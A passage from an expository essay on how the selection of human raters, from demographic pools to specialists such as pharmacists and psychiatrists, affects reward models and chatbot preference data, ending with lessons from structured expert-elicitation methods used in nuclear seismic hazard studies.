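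Kirk and colleagues point out that participants chose their own topics. If men asked more about subjects that one chatbot handled well, they would favour it even if they had the same taste in answers as women. The simulation can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of taste. Rankings from random samples of 100 were also noisy, and the top ten chatbots were close together. The samples were too small to guarantee a match on traits the researchers hadn't measured.

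The 2024 result is therefore about selecting among the models that existed at the time. Ali and colleagues ran a small version of the experiment Kirk and colleagues had wanted. Other researchers have since reused PRISM to study two stages in between: which answers reward models score highly, and which answers raters get to choose from.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven openly available reward models match the opinions of different demographic groups. One test used 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and a formula turned the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers given by people in 60 groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect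 match). A second test did the same with data from PRISM.

How closely a reward model's opinions matched people's depended mainly on which model was used. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models on the Pew questions. Overall, the models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking was very consistent for income groups (0.91) but much less so for ethnic groups (0.30). Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group barely improved the match.

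The formula may explain part of this. Suppose two reward models prefer the same answer to a yes-or-no question, but one scores the answers 0.2 apart and the other 4 apart. The formula turns these scores into splits of 55–45 and 98–2. Since few groups are nearly unanimous on a survey question, the first model will usually look more representative. A model whose scores are close together will also best match the most evenly divided groups, whatever their opinions. Elle's ranking may therefore partly reflect which groups are most divided.

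The study can't show how the raters affected the seven reward models, because the models had different base models, data and training. A reward model could match the opinions of less educated Southerners even if none of them rated its training data.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can still differ because of their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model on each. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training. When Christian and colleagues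 trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable.

The same raters can produce different values in different base models, so a fair test of rater pools has to use the same base model for each pool. Ali and colleagues did this, which makes their small differences better evidence about raters than Elle's larger ones. The test should also repeat the comparison on more than one base model, in case the effect of the raters depends on the model.

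### Views missing from the answers

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, religious raters can pick the kindest or the shortest, but the model can't learn from their choices to mention faith.

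To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country's population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was the standard answer from a Llama model. The researchers selected the other three to cover both ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them.

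The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal autonomy. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average positions fell in a secular and self-expressive region that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

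Developers usually get several candidate answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness. Of the sets of four answers produced this way, on average only 15% contained a traditional answer and only 30% contained one expressing survival values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

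| Value expressed in at least one of four answers | Repeated sampling | Asking for contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

Suppose people who want traditional answers make up a tenth of a pool that judges 1,000 sets of answers. They will judge about 100 sets, of which 15 will contain a traditional answer. Doubling their share of the pool would raise that number to 30. Keeping the same pool but asking for contrasting answers would raise it to 60.

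The researchers also tested whether the missing answers affect training. Using PRISM's prompts, they built three sets of candidate answers: repeated answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and contrasting answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then rated the answers, always favoring one chosen value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets beat the original model on that value about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on the contrasting answers won about 70–90% of the time.

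This experiment used simulated raters instead of people, which makes it a demanding test of how much rater selection can achieve. The simulated raters all wanted the same thing and looked for it every time, so they were more united than any pool a real developer could recruit. The models still learned almost nothing from them when the answers were too alike. Collecting answers from 21 different models didn't solve this, because they all leaned the same way.

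The method still left out traditional answers in 40% of cases, and the test covered only two broad scales. Asking for diverse values may also fail to supply missing facts. If every candidate answer tells a patient to take a double dose after missing one, a pharmacist can't choose a safe answer, however much weight her vote has. The developer would need to let her reject all the answers, correct one, or write her own.

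Zhang and colleagues used contrasting answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of over 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of their choices. A researcher could use these explanations to distinguish raters who knew the subject from those who liked the tone.

### Specialist preferences against general ones

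The ideal test of whether raters' expertise changes the model would train one reward model on specialists' choices and another on general raters' choices about the same answers. Few published studies do this. Most train on specialists' choices alone or compare a specialist reward model with general ones that differ in many other ways.

Some of the clearest evidence that the two kinds of preference data would differ comes from creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to the output of a prompted AI model 82.7% of the time, while lay judges did so 44.0% of the time. Lay judges tended to prefer text that flowed well and was easy to follow. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers had similarly opposite preferences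 on writing quality.

Under the standard reward formula, the experts' choices would score human writing 1.56 above AI writing, while the lay judges' choices would score it 0.24 below. In a mixed pool, experts would need about 16% of the weight for human writing to score higher. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* found a smaller gap between the two groups when the AI had trained on high-quality books. Experts then preferred the AI's writing 62.2% of the time and lay judges 68.9%. Replacing the raters would therefore matter much less for these texts than for the first set.

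The best training experiment is also about writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on edits by professional writers, treating the edited version as better than the original. Editing also lets the expert supply an answer the AI failed to write. On a test that combined five sets of writing preferences, existing language models and reward models did little better than chance, and the models trained on expert edits did best. In a separate check, experts agreed with the strongest of these models 66% of the time, or 72.2% when it rated one text clearly better than another.

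This is good evidence that a model can learn something from specialist data that ordinary reward models lack. It doesn't show that the editors' expertise was responsible, because the ready-made models had also learned from different texts for a different purpose. Careful amateurs editing the same paragraphs might have produced part of the gain.

Research in other fields has similar gaps. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) trained reward models for counselling that beat three leading general ones, but the preferences were synthetic, and two psychotherapists only checked their quality. The test also came from the same dataset as the training examples. In *MedGUIDE* (2025), six medical and biology experts scored 500 clinical questions, and a model trained on their scores rated another 15,500. The researchers would also need to train a model on lay people's scores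 to learn whether the experts were necessary. The reward model in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so it would be hard to isolate the contribution of medical knowledge.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers more subjects. Its raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. The project shows that selecting raters by expertise is practical for a large dataset. However, the type of rater changes with the subject, so a reward model's results on code can't show how ordinary raters would have done on the same code.

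Specialists may matter more as models improve. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the best human judgments can improve them further. A developer could look for these judgments without asking about credentials. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of the 227 raters in MultiPref, the dataset with two experts and two crowd workers per comparison, and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. The resulting models improved. But the estimate relies on how well a rater's choices fit the general pattern, so, like screening by agreement, it could penalize a pharmacist who is right when most other raters are wrong.

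### The missing experiment

A first version would need no new raters, because MultiPref already has specialist and crowd judgments of the same answers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to test another training method, notes that MultiPref also records raters' expertise and justifications. A researcher could train one reward model on the specialists' labels and another on the crowd workers', with the same base model, settings and number of labels. Each pair of answers has two specialist labels and two crowd labels, so training a separate model on each of the four would show how much reward models differ by chance when the type of rater stays the same. Repeating the experiment on Gemma and Llama would guard against the effect that Christian and colleagues found.

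This version might find little even if expertise matters. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters diverged in about 39% of MultiPref comparisons, but most of these weren't clear splits between specialists and crowd workers. Jha's results imply only about 265 clear reversals, a small number to learn a pattern from.

A stronger version would collect new judgments on questions where raters' knowledge should matter, such as several thousand about prescription drugs. Four rater pools would judge the same answers.

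| Pool | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists | Professional expertise |
| Patients who take the drugs, and their carers | Stake, and knowledge from experience |
| General raters matched to the census | Demographic balance |
| General raters without quotas | The baseline |

Every question should have contrasting candidate answers, including one that a pharmacist has written or corrected. Otherwise a null result might only mean that the raters had no useful choice to make. Each pool should give the same number of judgments, and the experiment should include two separately recruited groups of each kind of rater. Patients should also take a short test of what they know about their medicine, so the researchers can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of having something to lose.

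The researchers would then train a separate chatbot on each pool's preferences and test every chatbot on new questions. For factual accuracy, they could compare the answers with established dosing guidance, so that pharmacists don't set the standard for judging their own model. A new group of patients could judge whether they could follow the advice, and a new population sample could rate its tone. The most important measure would be how often each chatbot gives dangerous advice, because two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how many people they harm.

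## Specialists as raters and how far they agree

The missed tablet example assumes that all ten pharmacists choose the same answer. That is reasonable for a question about doubling a dose, but many questions for specialists leave room for professional opinion. If specialists disagree, a developer who hires only one may train a model on a view most of that person's colleagues would reject.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

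In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how far psychiatrists agree about chatbot answers. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models wrote 90 answers each. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each answer.

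The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It divides the variation in ratings into real differences between the answers, differences in how strict the raters are, and everything else, such as inconsistency or one rater's dislike of a particular answer:

ICC = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(raters) + σ²(everything else))

An ICC of 1 means that the ratings differ only because the answers do. An ICC below 0.40 is commonly considered poor, and the psychiatrists' ICCs were below that on every factor.

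| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (stating the AI's limits) | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability (practical next steps) | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
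| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

This version of the ICC, for absolute agreement, counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, distinguish it from a version that measures only whether raters put the answers in the same order. If one rater scores three answers 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2 and 3, the ICC is 1 for order but 0.33 for absolute agreement. Preference data depends on order, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. The psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more when choosing between pairs of answers than they did when rating them.

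The same caution applies to Krippendorff's alpha, which can be negative because some raters consistently score higher than others. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to −1 even though neither had ranked any answer above another. Jafari and colleagues take the alpha of −0.20 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but it could also reflect a consistent difference in how high the psychiatrists scored.

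The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. The mean distance between a rating and the three psychiatrists' average was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the most divisive subjects, but its table shows slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicide. The differences between subjects are modest. Even when two psychiatrists give an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 5, the mean distance is 0.44.

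### Safety, engagement and culture

The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists. Psychiatrist A put safety first, asking whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided direct harm. B cared most about engagement, because a safe but cold answer might make a person close the chat and never try again. C took a culturally informed approach. An answer that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot lacks information about whom its user can turn to, so C wanted it to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 92% of all answers a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4 for boundaries.

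Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible philosophies. The boundaries ratings support this, but the harm ratings fit less well. The paper describes psychiatrist C as seeing the most harm because C's harm scores were the highest. But a 5 on the printed scale means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least. If high scores did mean more harm, C would have thought the typical answer likely to cause death or irreversible injury, which is hard to believe. C more probably found the answers safe but inadequate. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after they rated the answers, so they may have given tidier reasons than the ones they used at the time.

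Averaging such ratings can favour an answer that nobody would choose. Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts, and psychiatrists with these three priorities give four possible answers the invented ratings here.

| Answer | Safety-first | Engagement-centred | Culturally informed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a crisis line and stops | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Talks warmly and agrees on a next step | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.33 |
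| States its limits and asks about family and community | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Does a little of each | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

A model trained on the averages would learn to write the fourth kind of answer, which is no psychiatrist's first choice. That may be acceptable, since all three find it passable. It would be worse if parts of the answer undermined one another, for example by inviting the user to talk and then cutting the conversation short with a disclaimer and a phone number. Jafari and colleagues show that the average matches no individual's standard, but they did not train a model on the averages to see whether it gives bad advice.

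Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average steadier. The reliability of an average of k raters is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The study's overall ICC for a single rater is 0.269. At that level of agreement, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.53, and it would take nine psychiatrists to pass 0.75. For ratings of boundaries alone, it would take 32. Their average would be stable, but it would still combine conflicting standards.

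### Who wrote the criteria and who applied them

Other studies report much better agreement, often using Cohen's kappa. This compares the share of cases on which two raters agree, p(observed), with the share expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, p(chance):

κ = (p(observed) − p(chance)) / (1 − p(chance))

Suppose two clinicians agree on 90% of answers. If each calls half the answers unsafe, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 5% unsafe, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero, because the two never called the same answer unsafe. Some statisticians think kappa is too low when one label is much more common than the other, and *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used an alternative for that reason.

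Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, report a kappa of 0.80 for ratings of chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. With advice from three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, the researchers wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. They tried the questions on three practice cases and refined those that produced poor agreement. Two raters without clinical training then applied them to 64 replies. The result shows that careful lay people can apply the questions consistently, but it doesn't show that psychiatrists would endorse the questions or agree with one another.

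OpenAI's HealthBench is better evidence about specialists because physicians applied its criteria as well as writing them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. These figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.36. OpenAI's own agreement figures are lower, at 55% to 75%, probably because they give equal weight to met and unmet criteria. HealthBench also has little data on suicide. Flathers and colleagues found that only 610 of its 5,000 conversations concerned mental health, and clinicians classed just 19 of those as mainly about suicide or self-harm.

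*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that clinicians can agree when rating how chatbots handle suicide risk. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, and reached an alpha of 0.77. They had trained together, received feedback after every 30 conversations, and used a form that broke five broad qualities into 30 specific items. They all worked for one company, Spring Health, and may have picked up the same habits there. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

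Agreement was lower in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a more varied group of clinicians from schools, hospitals, community services and private practice. Ten of them rated 30 chatbot conversations with simulated teenagers and reached an alpha of 0.55. Mock and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in specialty, setting and training. For instance, the clinicians found it hard to balance asking about risk against raising worries the teenager hadn't mentioned.

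| Study | Who shaped the criteria | Who applied them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Researchers, from existing frameworks | Three psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Reese and colleagues | Researchers advised by five clinicians | Two people without clinical training | Kappa 0.80 |
| HealthBench | Physicians | 186 physicians | Kappa about 0.36 |
| Bentley and colleagues | A company team, with outside clinicians' advice | Six clinicians at that company | Alpha 0.77 |
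| Mock and colleagues | Researchers and clinicians | Ten clinicians from varied settings | Alpha 0.55 |

These statistics are not interchangeable, so small differences between rows mean little. Large differences have several likely causes. One is that raters agree more on narrow questions. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians gave identical answers to 89.4% of specific items about chatbot replies but agreed on the severity of a user's suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. Neither figure corrects for chance. Another likely cause is that raters agree more on factual questions, since anyone can check whether a reply suggests professional help, whereas deciding whether it embellishes a delusion takes interpretation.

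Consensus procedures can make raters appear to agree more than they did. Reese's two raters discussed each disagreement and settled on one label, which became the standard for testing automated judges. The 0.80 measures their agreement before those discussions. Researchers should calculate agreement at that stage, because the settled labels alone would show no disagreement.

Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. The physicians agreed poorly on about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a developer can't assume that raters who agreed about one model will agree about the next.

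### Whether better rubrics would remove the disagreement

A poor rubric may explain some of the three psychiatrists' disagreement on boundaries. A score of 2 was for an answer that gave no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. No score covered an answer that gave no disclaimer but stayed within the AI's role, and psychiatrists A and C may have scored such answers differently. Two yes-or-no questions, one about the disclaimer and one about overstepping, would probably have brought their ratings much closer.

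They could still disagree about whether leaving out the disclaimer is a fault, so whoever writes the rubric has to decide. Under Bentley's rubric, failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI is a minor fault, which is closer to C's view. A clinician who shared A's view would still have to mark the answer down, and the agreement figure would not show her objection.

Rubrics written with clinicians' help can also contradict each other. Jafari's rubric gives top marks for a tailored, step-by-step plan, while Reese's treats any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault, on the grounds that nobody has shown that chatbots can safely advise people with psychosis. Raters could apply either rule with near-perfect agreement, but models trained on the two sets of ratings would learn opposite approaches to giving practical advice.

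Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because agreement would require one psychiatrist to abandon a defensible position. They also warn that long calibration may measure conformity to the group. SAFE-Teen's results partly support them, since its clinicians still disagreed after 11 rounds of work on the criteria. The Spring Health results show that training and specific items can produce high agreement, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

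Across HealthBench's 34 criteria, the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so replacing one criterion with another would do little to reduce disagreement. But the criteria all come from the same project, and much narrower ones might reduce it more.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because they agreed that the answer should admit the uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these differences explain only about 3% of the variation. Even so, if supplying the missing context lowered the 28.0% to 13.2%, the overall rate across these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. The real gain could be smaller, because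 vague conversations may differ in other ways. A developer should still try adding the missing details, such as the user's age and medication, before rewriting the rubric again.

### Sampling within a profession

A profession can contain several viewpoints, so a panel may need members from different groups within it, defined by characteristics such as school of practice, workplace and tolerance of risk. A psychiatrist in an emergency department and one who sees the same outpatients for years may judge a blunt instruction to call a crisis line differently. Suppose each of the three approaches in Jafari's study were held by a third of psychiatrists. Three psychiatrists chosen at random would include all three approaches only 22% of the time, and nine would do so 92% of the time. Recruiting one psychiatrist from each group would guarantee all three approaches with only three people.

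The groups are hard to identify. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they start. In their study, A and B both called their orientation "biopsychosocial", meaning they consider biological, psychological and social causes together. Only C added "cultural", so the declarations would have set C apart but not distinguished A from B. Recruiting by licence and experience would not have distinguished them either. A short trial in which candidates rate a few contested answers and explain their choices would work better.

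Grouping raters by viewpoint is worthwhile only if their viewpoints are stable. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so balancing strict and lenient graders would change little. More than 80% of the variation depended on neither the grader's strictness nor the criterion. Some of it may still reflect viewpoints that appear only in certain cases, such as when deciding whether to send an anxious patient to hospital.

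A developer who finds stable viewpoints among raters should keep each viewpoint's scores separate. A crisis line can then give more weight to clinicians who put immediate safety first. For a general chatbot, whose next user is unknown, Jafari and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a reason for caution or human review.

Patients belong on some of these panels because they can report effects that clinicians have to guess at. Psychiatrist B worried that a cold answer would drive people away, and C thought users needed a reminder that they were talking to a machine. Someone who has used a chatbot during a crisis can say whether such a reminder helped or felt like a rejection. None of these studies had patients rate the same answers as the clinicians. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked whether their simulated teenagers were realistic. A patient's reaction doesn't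 prove a good outcome, though, because, as A pointed out, a reassuring answer may feel supportive now and delay treatment for years.

### How little three raters can establish

Jafari and colleagues rightly call their result an existence proof, because three qualified psychiatrists disagreed substantially about the same answers. With only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how common each approach is or whether there are many others. The narrow range of uncertainty around the overall ICC, from 0.245 to 0.293, reflects how precisely the study measured agreement among these three, and the ICC for a different three could fall well outside it.

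Agreement among three people would prove little more. If all three had approved an answer, as many as 63% of psychiatrists could still reject it, at the usual 95% confidence level. One unusual rater can also change the agreement score substantially. When three clinicians decided which extra conversations belonged in the mental health part of HealthBench, their agreement score was 0.49, but it rose to 0.84 when one lenient reviewer was excluded.

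The study also can't separate a psychiatrist's settled views from inconsistency, because nobody rated the same answer twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. C's ratings for boundaries were too uniform to be random, but inconsistency could explain some of the disagreement on other factors. Researchers could test this by asking 30 or more psychiatrists from different settings to rate the same answers twice, several weeks apart.

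## The record of structured expert panels

Nuclear regulators had to deal with disagreeing specialists long before AI developers did. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Experts within each study disagreed considerably, and the two studies' average results also differed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), committee members Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues concluded that the differences usually came more from how the studies were run than from the earth science.

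The committee's method is a kind of structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their judgments. Similar methods have helped estimate volcanic hazards, disease transmission and sea level rise. They have a much longer record than any expert panel in AI feedback, and their accuracy has sometimes been measured.

### How organizers choose a panel

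In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) advise organizers to define the decision and the quantities they need before looking for experts, and to use experts only where data are missing or inadequate. "Is this chatbot's advice on blood thinners good?" is too vague for a panel. Organizers could instead ask, "Of 1,000 patients who double a dose after missing one, how many will have a serious bleed within a week?", because somebody could in principle measure the answer.

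The question determines what kinds of knowledge the panel needs. Seismic studies usually have one team for the sources of earthquakes and another for how the shaking reaches the site. The question about bleeding might need a pharmacologist, a doctor who treats bleeds, and someone who knows how patients actually take their tablets.

NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) recommends assembling a pool of candidates and comparing them against written criteria, including published research, experience of the region or a similar one, enough free time, and willingness to defend a position. Telling people the criteria in advance gives the organizers grounds to remove a member who doesn't do the work or can't be impartial.

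Asking experts to nominate other experts is a common way to find candidates, but it tends to turn up people who already know one another. To counter this in a study of the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked each participant to name three experts and three people who wouldn't necessarily count as experts but might have some insight. In a study of a drug, pharmacists might name a helpline nurse or a patient who has taken it for decades in the second group.

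Demographics play a small part in choosing expert panels. Hanea and colleagues want panels to vary in age, gender and experience as well as subject knowledge, because they treat these traits as stand-ins for different ways of thinking. They don't ask panels to match the proportions of the population, and panels are too small to do so. The usual advice is to have four to ten members, and a proportional share for a group that makes up 6% of the population would be about half a seat on a panel of eight.

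### Rival schools and conflicts of interest

Many of the best-informed people have a favourite theory, often their own. SSHAC studies deal with this by giving people different jobs. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it. Resource experts explain a set of data without arguing for any interpretation. A separate team of evaluators questions both, decides how much weight each model deserves, and writes down its reasons. The organizers are supposed to invite people who developed competing and controversial models, so that they can make their case without being evaluators.

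Evaluators have to be willing to criticize their own published work. They may argue for it during an agreed part of a workshop, provided everyone knows they have switched roles. The NRC reports that some who did this revealed weaknesses in their own models and even proposed that the team not use those models.

The guidelines recommend documenting conflicts of interest but don't automatically disqualify people who have them. This is sensible in a small field, where a ban could exclude most of the experts. No single organization should dominate the team, and members speak for themselves rather than their employers. The guidelines also suggest hiding the absolute hazard figures early in a study, so that evaluators can't steer towards a result that suits the plant's existing design. AI developers can take a similar precaution by not telling raters which company's model wrote an answer.

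A second panel, typically of four to seven people, watches the work from the start. Its members check that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices, but they don't have to agree with the evaluators' conclusions. The study isn't complete until they confirm in a letter that the team has done both.

The sponsor still has a lot of influence. It may be the company that needs a licence for the plant. It appoints the project manager, who selects the chair of the review panel and helps select the other reviewers. Once work begins, the sponsor may attend workshops only as an observer, and regulators can attend too. An AI company that set up a panel would have the same power over appointments. It could give up some of this power by letting an outside body choose the reviewers and by publishing every declaration of interest.

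### Defensible interpretations instead of a headcount

The committee originally wanted a panel to represent the views of the whole informed technical community. Budnitz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the northeastern United States. With equal weights, each member of a five-person panel has 20% of the influence. But if the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would take this view seriously, 1% is a fairer weight. Budnitz and colleagues compare this adjustment to correcting a stratified sample in which one group has too many members.

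That is still a headcount, though a more careful one. Under the 2018 guidelines, evaluators should instead capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. Evaluators must leave out any interpretation they find indefensible rather than give it a small weight to look inclusive. The expert who was certain of catastrophe would therefore get no weight unless he could support his view. A well-supported view that only one seismologist in a hundred holds could get much more than 1% of the weight, because the team has to justify its weights on technical grounds.

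An ordinary reward model does the opposite, because it counts raters' choices whatever their reasons.

SSHAC panels don't have to agree about the science. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things experts might agree on: a single value, a probability distribution for that value, a distribution that represents the panel's views, and one that represents the views of the wider scientific community. They aim for the fourth because they found that experts who disagree about the science can often agree on how to describe the disagreement. Psychiatrists who disagree about how a chatbot should respond in a crisis might likewise agree on a list of the main approaches and the evidence for each.

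The weak point is that somebody has to decide what is defensible. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement. Nobody can quickly check the estimates against observations either, because they describe shaking so strong that a site should experience it about once in 10,000 years.

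SSHAC's record therefore mostly shows where the method has been used. American nuclear plants used it to reassess their earthquake hazards after the Fukushima disaster, and organizers have also applied it in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. This is good evidence that rival experts can complete a joint assessment that regulators will use, but much weaker evidence that the assessments are accurate.

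### Four other methods

Other elicitation methods differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and who produces the final answer. In a Delphi study, experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually until they agree or stop changing their minds. In the Sheffield method, experts make private estimates and then meet, and a facilitator helps them settle on one distribution. In IDEA (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make a private estimate, discuss the reasons and make a second private estimate, and the organizers average the results. Roger Cooke's method tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well.

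| Method | Whom organizers look for | Discussion | How the judgments are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | People who know the subject and can take part remotely | Usually only anonymous feedback | A summary of the last round |
| Sheffield | A small group that can reason together | Yes, after private estimates | The group agrees on a distribution |
| IDEA | A varied group, not only people of high standing | Yes, between two private estimates | A mathematical average |
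| Cooke | People who know the subject and will take a test | Very little | A weighted average based on test results |

When Hanea and colleagues reviewed the last three, nobody had compared them in a large enough experiment. They knew of only one study that had measured the accuracy of the Sheffield method. In that study, the distribution that three experts agreed on was better than any of their first estimates.

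IDEA has had larger tests. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 quantities, such as the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. The groups' average estimates were almost always closer to the actual results than those of their individual members, and the second round of estimates was more accurate than the first.

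### How Cooke's method scores an expert

*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, sets out the scoring. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, known as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance the true value is below the first, a 50% chance it is below the second, and a 95% chance it is below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

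Some of the questions are test questions whose answers the organizers know, or will soon learn, but the expert doesn't. With 20 of these, a well-calibrated expert expects 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals. Let N be the number of test questions, pᵢ the expected share of true values in interval i, and sᵢ the actual share. The test statistic is

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose an expert gets five true values in each interval. Every sᵢ is then 0.25, and the statistic is

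2 × 20 × [0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45)] ≈ 20.4

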